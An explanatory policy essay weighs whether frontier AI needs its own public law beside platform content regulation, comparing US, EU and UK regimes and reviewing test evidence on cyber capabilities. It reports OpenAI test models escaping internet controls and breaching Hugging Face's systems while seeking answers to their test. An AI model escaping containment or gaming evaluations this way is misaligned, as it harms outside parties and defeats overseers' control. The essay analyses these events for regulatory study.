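# Should frontier AI have its own public law, separate from the regulation of platform content?

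## The question and the two bodies of law it compares

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Governments in Europe, the United States and Britain are deciding whether these models need their own binding public law. Since the 1990s, they have made laws about what online services such as message boards and social networks carry, and much of the present debate concerns how far those laws can cover frontier AI. A chatbot that produces an illegal image is similar to a platform that hosts one, but the comparison is much weaker for a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers, because nobody has posted anything.

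### Public law and private governance

Public law, in the wide sense, consists of two kinds of rules. The first are binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces against companies and individuals, such as a licence requirement, a duty to report accidents or a fine. The second are rules that bind the authority itself. British lawyers often use the term only for the second kind. The Public Law Project's *What is public law*, for example, uses it for the law that makes public bodies act lawfully, rationally, fairly and compatibly with human rights. Law Wales, a guide to Welsh law, divides the check on a public body into whether the right body acted within its powers and whether it used those powers properly, which includes acting reasonably, proportionately and by a fair procedure.

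When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fines a social network, its power to do so is part of the rules on companies. The network's right to argue in court that Ofcom exceeded its powers or denied it a hearing is part of the rules on the state. A plan to regulate AI developers also involves both sets of rules, even when its sponsors have written only one.

Private governance, unlike public law, consists of rules that a company or an industry sets for itself and enforces through contract, corporate structure or reputation. A platform's terms of service are private governance, and so is an AI developer's published policy on testing its models. The border with public law can be hard to see, and a voluntary promise can become part of a legal regime within a few years. In 2016 the European Commission published a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, and Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter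 and YouTube signed it, promising to review most user notifications within 24 hours. No law obliged them to join, but a public body had drafted the code and later published reports on their performance. A code on disinformation followed in 2018. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) describes how the EU planned to let the largest platforms use the revised version of that code as one way to meet a binding duty to reduce risk.

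### Three ways to regulate what platforms carry

Platform content regulation is law on how online services handle material that their users post, share or find. In *Platform Responsibility*, Trachtman defines platforms as services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public, and he treats hosting user-generated content as their main distinguishing feature. When a user posts something unlawful, the company that hosted it may also be liable. Intermediary immunity is a rule that it is not, sometimes with conditions. One example applies to all three systems below. A user posts an advertisement for illegal drugs, and a buyer is harmed.

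Under the American rule, which dates from 1996, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Act (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, so a platform may moderate but does not have to. Much of the immunity's breadth comes from an early appeal ruling, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the court barred suits over a publisher's traditional editorial functions, such as choosing to publish, withdraw or alter content, and judges using this standard have dismissed claims of defamation, negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking. Trachtman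 points out that the immunity holds even after someone has told the platform about the harm. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy or, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims. Nor does it cover content that the service itself created or developed, even in part. Claims that a service has a defective design have had mixed results. In the drug example, the buyer can sue the seller, but a suit against the platform for carrying the advertisement will probably fail.

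European law makes the immunity depend on what the company knows. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host was not liable for illegal content if it had no actual knowledge of it, or if it removed the content quickly once it found out. In cases about Google and eBay, the European Court of Justice refused this protection to services that play an active role and so gain knowledge or control of what they host. Member states could not order platforms to monitor everything. The Directive left enforcement largely to those states and to voluntary codes, with uneven results; a German statute of 2017 gave social networks 24 hours after a complaint to take down manifestly unlawful posts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022 and which became fully applicable in February 2024, keeps the conditional immunity and adds duties that grow with the type and size of the service.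 *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. A platform that carries the drug advertisement can therefore be held liable only if it knows about the advertisement and does not act quickly to remove it. A platform must also run a working channel for complaints, even if no one has ever posted such an advertisement there.

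Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates companies' systems and treats individual posts mainly as evidence about those systems. The official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) call providers' obligations under its central part "duties of care". These duties fall on search services and on "user-to-user" services, where people come across what others have posted. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) lists the main steps as assessing the risk of illegal content, putting protections in place, and then keeping records and reviewing them. Providers must act against a list of priority offences, which includes terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud and the sale of drugs or weapons, without waiting for a complaint. Further duties protect children from material that is lawful for adults. The UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer gives the maximum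 fine as £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The illegal-content duties have applied since March 2025, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027. In the case of the drug advertisement, Ofcom would ask whether the platform had assessed the risk of drug dealing and taken proportionate steps against it, which the presence of one advertisement would not settle.

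### What a frontier model is

A general-purpose AI model is a large program that a company trains on large amounts of text, images and other data until it can do many kinds of work, such as writing, answering questions, producing computer code and carrying out tasks with other software. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. The term is awkward to use in a statute because a model leaves the class when better ones overtake it, even though the model itself has not changed. Legislators who want a fixed line often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Many more companies build products on these models without training any themselves.

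A host receives its content from its users. A model composes its output when a user prompts it, and quite possibly nobody has written those sentences before. The exchange may stay between one person and the machine, with no audience and so no other user to complain. Some systems go further and act: an agent, in this vocabulary, is a system that uses a model to take steps such as running code or sending messages, and it can do damage without publishing a word. There is also a difference of timing. The finished model exists before the public can use it, so the developer or an inspector can test it in advance. (A platform can test its recommendation software in advance as well, but not its users.)

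Real products blur the contrast, as Britain's Online Safety Act shows. In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained on the government's behalf that the Act covers a chatbot if the product also meets the definition of a search service or a user-to-user service. It does not cover a chatbot that draws its answers only from its underlying model and has no feature for sharing content. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described some chatbots as outside the regime if they let people interact only with the chatbot or do not search multiple websites for their replies. Two chatbots could therefore run on the same model and give the same dangerous answer, but have different legal positions because one of them searches the web.

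Section 230 draws a similar distinction. The immunity covers information that "another" person or company provided, and the U.S. Code counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. A user's post clearly comes from another person, but a company would have to argue that someone else provided its chatbot's answer, which its model composes from a user's prompt and from patterns in other people's writing.

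### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it imposes a duty before any harm has happened, and *ex post* if it imposes a consequence after harm. Driving is subject to both kinds. New drivers must pass a test before driving alone, however careful they are. A driver who later hits a cyclist may have to pay damages, but this liability reaches only people who cause harm and can be identified and sued.

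The laws described above involve both kinds of rule. Section 230 mostly takes away an *ex post* consequence, the lawsuit. A risk assessment under the Online Safety Act is an *ex ante* duty, although Ofcom allows a new service three months after launch to complete one, so a user could come to harm before it is due. The duty still counts as *ex ante* because every service covered by the Act owes an assessment, whether or not anything has gone wrong. This difference in timing could matter a good deal for a frontier model, since a duty to test before release and a duty to report soon afterwards are both *ex ante* rules but require very different things of a developer. A fine can enforce either type of rule, since a regulator may impose one after an injury or because a company skipped its assessment, even if nobody was hurt.

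### Four answers

People who agree that frontier AI can do harm still disagree about which law should deal with it, and they hold roughly four positions.

A separate regime for frontier models is meant to regulate the company that trains the model, at the point where the risk arises, whether or not the model's output ever appears on a platform. The European Union took this approach in the AI Act of 2024, which gives general-purpose models their own chapter, and California's legislature did so in 2025 with a statute addressed to frontier developers.

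The British government is the clearest supporter of extending platform law to chatbots. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to put all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties, DW reported, after an outcry over Grok, a chatbot that had let users create and share sexualised fake images of women and children. Hanson and Levitt then tabled an amendment that would let a minister do this by regulation and give Ofcom matching powers. It covered both illegal material that an AI service generates and the use of such a service to commit or facilitate priority offences, so it went somewhat beyond speech. The amended bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), but in November Ofcom still described the new duties as something the government planned to introduce. Woodhouse records complaints that the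 Act threatens free expression and privacy, and others that it is too weak, including on AI.

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook made the classic case for relying on existing general law. He compared a special law of the internet to a "law of the horse", which is unnecessary because the ordinary law of contract, property and injury already covers buying horses and being kicked by them. The British government, under an earlier prime minister, took a similar line on AI in its March 2023 white paper, which asked existing regulators to apply common principles within their remits and put off new legislation. Trachtman partly accepts Easterbrook's argument for platforms. He thinks that in theory they need little substantive law of their own, but that the speed and volume of activity on them call for special structures and procedures, and that a new medium may sometimes justify changes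 of substance too. It is disputed whether the same reservation applies to AI models.

**Private or hybrid oversight.** Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board outside the company to review some of its content decisions, and some people see the board as a template for AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed a hybrid in which developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, while the state licensed those regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. A variant uses an independent verifier, a private body that checks a developer's safety practices with the government's authority or under its supervision.

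A government can combine these answers. It could require frontier developers to run safety tests, let licensed verifiers carry them out, apply platform law to illegal images made by a chatbot, and leave injured people free to sue under ordinary law. The EU already combines instruments for platforms, using the DSA together with a separate regulation on terrorist content and with voluntary codes. The answers exclude one another only when a legislature makes them, for example by granting immunity from the general law of liability or, in the United States, by passing a federal statute that displaces state law (preemption).

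### The order of the decision

A legislator first has to decide what the law would regulate, because laws on posts, model outputs, agents' actions and developers would apply to different companies. The next step is to assess how large the harms are, whether anyone can undo them, and who bears them. Free-speech law may rule out some responses to those harms, especially in the United States, so it helps to know its limits before drafting.

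Only then does it make sense to choose the form of the duty, which could be disclosure, an outside audit or prior approval. Each requires more of the state than the one before, so the next question is whether the government has the staff, expertise, access, money and powers to apply its own rule. That capacity affects the choice of institution, public or private, old or new. The law then has to limit what that institution may do with its power. The last step is to address mixed cases, such as a chatbot inside a social network, which fall under both bodies of law. A legislator may well have to repeat these steps, since a duty that seemed right at first can prove impossible for any existing agency to enforce.

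## What would the rule regulate: posts, model outputs, agents' actions or developers?

Suppose someone uses an AI image service to make a sexual picture of a classmate and posts it on a social network. By then, a company has trained a model that can make such pictures, an app has accepted the request, and the model has generated the picture. A legislature could write a rule for any of these stages or for the post itself. Each rule would bind different people, and platform law ordinarily covers only the post.

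### Where a rule can attach

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the possible targets of regulation by role: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build applications on models, "enabling" platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and end users. Because one company can play several roles, the paper advises lawmakers to regulate the role, whoever performs it. Google, for example, rents out computing, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells the Gemini assistant. For a comparison with platform law, it is more useful to sort rules by their subject matter.

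| What the rule is about | An American example | Can platform law reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, made owners of very large computing clusters report them | No |
| The finished model | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans for models above a compute threshold | No |
| The system sold to users | Illinois bans AI therapy chatbots | Only if the product also counts as a platform or search service |
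| An output | California requires developers to make it possible to mark AI-generated content as such | Only if the product also counts as a platform or search service |
| An output that someone publishes | The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes platforms remove fake intimate images after a notice | Yes |
| An agent's action | California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Only where the agent acts through a platform |
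| The developing company | California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue developers that break their own safety frameworks | No |

The British chatbots described earlier, which fall inside or outside the Online Safety Act depending on whether they search the web, belong in the two middle rows. An agent that buys chemicals or hires a courier has to go through a marketplace, and Curl and Rozenshtein call such sites the last major chokepoint before harm. But the site often cannot tell an agent from a human customer. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has proposed that agents carry a credential, like a licence plate. That would help with honest operators, but much less with people who want to hide what their agent is doing.

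Rules early in this chain are easier to enforce but less precise. Regulators can count chips, and a single company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them, but a limit on chips constrains medical research as much as weapons work. Rules late in the chain can target one bad use, but someone has to monitor the uses, and enforcement may come only after the harm is done, such as when a fake picture has already spread around a school.

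Under one principle of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this to a chatbot that gives false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company selling the app could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. They suggest looking first to developers and application companies when a system fails unpredictably, and to users when the misuse is deliberate. For sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, they suggest that everyone in the chain might share liability. So even a rule that covered only outputs probably shouldn't target the same party in every case.

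### Immunity when the service writes the answer

Intermediary immunity, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide, fits AI output badly because the company's own product generates the text. Section 230 would cover that text only if a court accepted that someone else had provided it.

Abiri (2024), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, thinks American courts may well distinguish generating content from moderating or curating it. He quotes the technology-policy scholar Matt Perault, who argued in 2023 that large language models are "information content providers", Section 230's term for those who create or develop information. The statute gives such providers no immunity for what they create. Abiri presents his view of the courts as a forecast and adds that the law may develop differently across jurisdictions.

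In its defence, a company could point out that the user's question sometimes already contains the defamatory claim. But even a company that only helped to develop the information counts as a provider, and composing a paragraph looks like more than passing one on. The defence is stronger when the chatbot retrieves a newspaper article and quotes it, because a third party wrote the words and the service resembles a search engine. A summary of the article falls somewhere in between. On this reading, the immunity could cover one sentence of an answer and not the next, which would make the rule very hard to litigate.

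If a company is strictly liable for every false sentence its model produces, it may make the model refuse to discuss anything risky, including things that are true. Abiri sees the same dilemma here as with social media, and Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about models that avoid complex or sensitive topics. This is a reason for Congress to consider some protection for AI companies, but it does little to show that the 1996 text already provides it.

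Plaintiffs can also challenge a chatbot's design. One mother sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that the product's design was defective. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. A design claim concerns the system sold to users, so a court may be able to resolve it without deciding who wrote each message.

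Europe's conditional immunity also fits chatbots badly in practice. A host keeps its immunity by removing illegal material once it knows about it. A chatbot's answer may exist only in one user's window, and deleting that copy does not stop the model from producing the same answer for someone else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it found an intruder in part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that the models and datasets it offers to the public had been tampered with.

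OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the incident had occurred while it was testing several of its models on cybersecurity tasks, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for datasets containing answers to the test they were taking, and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent.

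Almost none of the rows in the table above apply here. Nobody had posted anything, no customer had bought the system, and the model had not gone through a release at which someone might have inspected it. Hugging Face is a platform, so platform law covers what its users upload, but that law did not help when an outsider's agent caused trouble inside its internal systems. Section 230 would also have little bearing on a lawsuit over the break-in, because the claim would treat OpenAI as an intruder or a careless operator, not as a publisher.

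What happened inside OpenAI before the breach matters more for the choice of rule. According to CyberScoop (2026), the company concluded that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, and that alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the same technical report, stated that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and had failed to act on them. This account comes largely from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the earlier weeks, which are the ones of interest to a regulator.

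### Regulating the company

A year before the break-in, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a frontier law should regulate companies and address all their risky activity. Their sample clause would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the covered companies would have to do, which could range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

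Much of their case is against the obvious alternative, a rule triggered by training compute. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as a rough proxy for danger. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also do better with more computing time per question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

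A rule based on training compute must also define what counts toward the total, such as whether to include the computing used to generate synthetic training data or a run that failed halfway and had to restart. It must also say whether a more efficient successor designed by a model inherits that model's legal status. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute could answer these questions, but they worry that American states would answer them differently and that companies would keep their models just under whatever threshold resulted.

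A legislature could regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as a robust tendency to deceive, instead of relying on a proxy. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. This objection is probably the best point in the paper, because the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about these systems.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a pill does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Their approach also avoids having to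 define when an adjusted model counts as "new", since the company could report at intervals on everything it trains, stores or runs.

The Hugging Face incident fits this argument well. A duty concerning how a developer contains and monitors its tests could have applied in May, when the behaviour first appeared. A duty that began at release would not have applied at all. (A rule about models could also have worked, if its drafters had remembered to cover internal use.)

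Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two weaknesses in their proposal. The first is that a developer might split its research among subsidiaries so that none spends a billion dollars. They reply that courts and bank regulators already look through such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier the trick would be easy to spot. That seems right. Their answer about smaller firms is less reassuring. Spending is a proxy too, and the threshold deliberately excludes small laboratories, whatever they manage to build. If dangerous abilities become cheap enough to spread well behind the frontier, they concede, regulating the largest developers would no longer be adequate, though they think it would still be necessary. They admit that they have no "very good answer" to the remaining risk, but mention restrictions on possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, and large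 investments in making infrastructure harder to attack.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during its training, makes this problem worse. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, alter and run the model. An entity-based law can govern the decision to publish, but afterwards the people whose conduct matters may be thousands of strangers who spend nothing on research, some of them abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein add that it may be unfair to blame the original developer when one of hundreds of applications built on its model goes wrong.

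### Generative AI as another digital medium

Abiri argues that generative AI is not new enough to need a law of its own. Search engines select what people read, social networks rank it, and chatbots now write it. In each case, a few global companies use machine learning and large stores of data to shape public knowledge. In his view, the services also cause the same harms. They bypass local editors and norms and sort people into echo chambers, and a chatbot that adapts to its user could create an echo chamber for a single person.

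Abiri thinks that laws built around measurable risks miss most of this. If the EU classed chatbots as high-risk under the AI Act, which he considers unlikely, developers would have to check their training data for bias and gaps. They would still make money from attention and personal data, and the cost of compliance might even push them towards advertising. He would rather borrow ideas from the debate on social media, including conditional immunity, more competition, a duty of loyalty to users over their data, and a role for local institutions in moderation. Search and social media went largely unregulated for decades, and he fears that lawmakers impressed by a supposed revolution will repeat the mistake.

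This argument is persuasive for outputs in aggregate. If millions of people ask the same chatbot about an election, a consistent slant in its answers matters even when no single answer is unlawful, and a laboratory test for dangerous abilities would not be designed to detect that slant. The argument is less convincing for a single output in a private conversation, because much of platform law relies on other people seeing a post and complaining about it.

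In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object to fitting AI into older categories, which they call an "analogy trap". If lawmakers treat AI as a platform, a product and a piece of infrastructure by turns, they get rules that overlap and conflict. They argue that the platform analogy leads to remedies for individuals, such as explanations and appeals, and deals rather poorly with effects on public discourse as a whole. Abiri cares most about those effects, although his proposals on competition and business models do go beyond individual remedies. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes treating some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor, beside people, states and enterprises, without granting them personhood. A statute would still need a defendant that can pay or obey, and for now that means a person or an organisation.

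Abiri's argument mostly doesn't cover agents' actions. The intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, had no audience and didn't affect public debate. Abiri also accepts that risk regulation works well for national security and public health, so a supporter of a separate frontier law could agree with nearly everything he writes about media.

### The law of the horse

Easterbrook's objection is broader, because it applies to platform law as much as to AI law. He argued in 1996, partly, that lawmakers who write special rules for a fast-moving technology they barely understand will probably get them wrong, while general rules have already survived many kinds of dispute. Much existing law already applies to AI, which supports his objection. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that criminal law, tort and professional rules already cover hacking, defamation and malpractice. A lawyer must check a citation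 whether it came from a legal database or a chatbot. Agencies for medicines, road safety, employment and securities already have staff and powers that extend to products containing AI.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, give a more technical reason to distrust a general AI statute. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and produce computer code, and those uses raise different worries. They share technical features, such as model size or computing power, so a rule for all of them will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues want rules about particular uses and their effects. They agree with Easterbrook only in part, since they allow that the unique risks of generative AI may call for new policies.

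The legal scholar Kenji Yoshino took up the "law of the horse" argument for discrimination law in 2026, and the argument looks strong in that field. An employer who turns people away because of their race has discriminated, whether a manager or a program did the sorting. By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan read HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on automated decisions, as plausibly requiring a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the network's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. A special law would also have to define a fair algorithm, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. The difficulty for general law is proof, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her, let alone how.

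Easterbrook's argument for relying on ordinary law also works fairly well for other outputs, and lawmakers can fill the gaps one at a time, as many American states did for fake intimate images. But the argument depends on whether Section 230 immunity covers what a chatbot writes. If it does, a person whom the chatbot defames cannot use ordinary defamation law against the company, because a special internet statute has already displaced it. Anyone who shares Easterbrook's preference for ordinary law therefore has good reason to want the immunity read narrowly.

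Agents are a harder case for him. Breaking into a company's computers is already illegal, but prosecutors generally have to prove intent, and OpenAI says its models acted contrary to the tasks it had set them. A negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent. Hugging Face could identify the developer, which had money to pay, and the missed warnings would be evidence of carelessness. Where AB 316 applies, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. In May, though, when the behaviour had appeared inside OpenAI, no outsider had yet suffered a loss to sue over. Compensation afterwards may be good enough for an intrusion as limited as this one, but it is a poor substitute for prevention when the damage is greater than the developer could pay.

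## How do the harms compare in size, reversibility and who pays?

No frontier model is known to have caused more damage than its developer could pay for. Platforms have been linked to serious harm for well over a decade. Legislators who compare the two are therefore weighing past harm linked to platforms against predictions of harm from frontier models, and those predictions rest largely on tests.

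### Five measures

| Measure | Harm through platform content | Harm from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Mass violence that people incite partly online | A cyberattack on many essential services, or help with a biological weapon |
| Frequency | Daily, and mostly small | Serious incidents are rare so far, and the worst case has not happened |
| Reversibility | Good for a wrongly deleted post, poor for a copied image or a lost life | Often poor, since stolen data stays stolen |
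| Tracing the cause | Easy for a single post, hard for effects on health or politics | Easy if the developer keeps logs and cooperates, hard if an attacker runs a private copy |
| Victims | Mostly users, with grave exceptions | Often outsiders who never dealt with the developer |

The case for treating frontier harms differently depends less on their average cost, which combines size and frequency, than on whether anyone can repair them or pay for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud on platforms costs ten million people $1,000 each in a year, and that a frontier model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster. The fraud costs $10 billion a year and the disaster, on average, $2 billion. But banks and courts can keep operating through a year of ordinary fraud, whereas a single loss of $200 billion could bankrupt the company responsible and leave most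 victims without compensation.

Reversibility does not neatly separate the harms of frontier AI from those of platforms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) proposes four criteria for deciding when a risk threatens a whole system: the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual injuries, irreversibility, and complexity that lets one failure set off others. Platform harms meet several of these criteria. Misinformation can reach millions of people within hours, and a platform that corrects nearly every individual mistake can still leave lasting damage, because deleting posts does not restore a society's lost trust in its sources of information.

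The difference between users and outsiders matters because users have some power over the company: they can complain or leave for a competitor. A hospital patient whose records an AI agent steals may never have heard of the developer and has no subscription to cancel. Hugging Face was an outsider in this sense when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

### The gravest platform harms

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later found that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. Many of the victims were not really Facebook users, and their deaths were irreversible. Facebook's share of the blame is very hard to determine, because soldiers did the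 killing and might have done it anyway. Even with that uncertainty, the harm in Myanmar was graver than any yet known to have come from a frontier model.

Platforms can also cause harm that builds up over years in a single person. In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube in a lawsuit brought by a young woman. She had argued that their services were addictive by design and had damaged her mental health from childhood. Like the lawsuits against chatbot companies described earlier, hers challenged the design of a product. She knew which services she had used, and she found a court that would hear her case. Other injured users may be able to do the same, although one jury's verdict does not bind the next and scientists still disagree about how much social media harms young people.

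Frontier models could cause harm as large as platforms do, or larger, by a different route that involves no post and perhaps no user. That is a better argument for a frontier law than claiming that platform harms are minor, which would be wrong.

### What the tests have found

The strongest public evidence concerns hacking, and much of it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests is The Last Ones, a simulated computer network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best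 model. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

A newer version of the same model soon did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do.

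AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which simulates a company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, after an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

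This result calls for caution because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and an error in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, though still no passwords. The network had automated protection but no security team. Help Net Security lists other differences from real networks, including the absence of cloud services and a Windows security feature that AISI had to turn off. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

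In eight months, the best models went from beating a weakly defended network in 3 out of 10 attempts to beating a much better defended one every time. That pace may matter to a legislature as much as the result, because few parliaments could pass a major statute in eight months.

OpenAI had already judged GPT-6 Astra to be "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model to qualify. In tests led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a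 computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control. On a set of 20 recent browser flaws, it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

OpenAI was rating its own product under its own definition. It had a commercial reason to avoid a rating that called for more safeguards before release, but a reputation for dangerous power can also be good advertising. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's danger for this reason. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some of them pointed out that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. That could equally mean that both models were dangerous. AISI's tests of Astra offer some independent support for OpenAI's rating, though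 they do not test OpenAI's definition directly.

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether language models helped 153 novices with laboratory biology and found no significant effect. This counts against the claim that the models of the time could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a moderate effect. To illustrate with invented figures, if the researchers had split the group evenly and the true success rate was 10 per cent without a model and 20 per cent with one, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 40 per cent of the time by the usual statistical standard. The trial also provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model.

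The present evidence for a frontier AI law is stronger for cyberattacks than for pandemics, although a pandemic could do more harm.

### Why a 1 per cent failure rate can be too high

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add software that blocks many of the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that they stop all of 1,000 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

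1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996, or about 99.996 per cent.

If safeguards let through one attempt in 100, a failure is more likely than not after 69 attempts. If they let through one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts falls to about 10 per cent, but a popular model may face far more attempts than that.

A moderation system with the same error rate can work quite well. Out of 1,000 posts that break the rules, it misses about ten. If those posts advertise counterfeit handbags, users report some of them and the platform takes them down late. The system will also delete some innocent posts, whose authors can appeal. The platform can judge itself by its average performance because most single errors are small and correctable, but a good average offers little reassurance when one error could lead to a disaster.

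The type of service matters little here, because a moderation system may also fail disastrously by missing a single post, such as a call to attack a particular mosque. However, such posts are a small part of what moderators deal with, while a model's safeguards against weapons and serious hacking exist mainly for cases where one miss could be disastrous.

Real attacks differ from this calculation in two ways. Attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a trick can share it, and a company can close the accounts of people who keep trying. An attacker who gets past the safeguards also still needs skill, perhaps equipment, and a target with poor defences. If only one in 10,000 successful attempts to get past the safeguards led to a disaster, the chance of disaster over the 1,000 attempts would be about 0.1 per cent.

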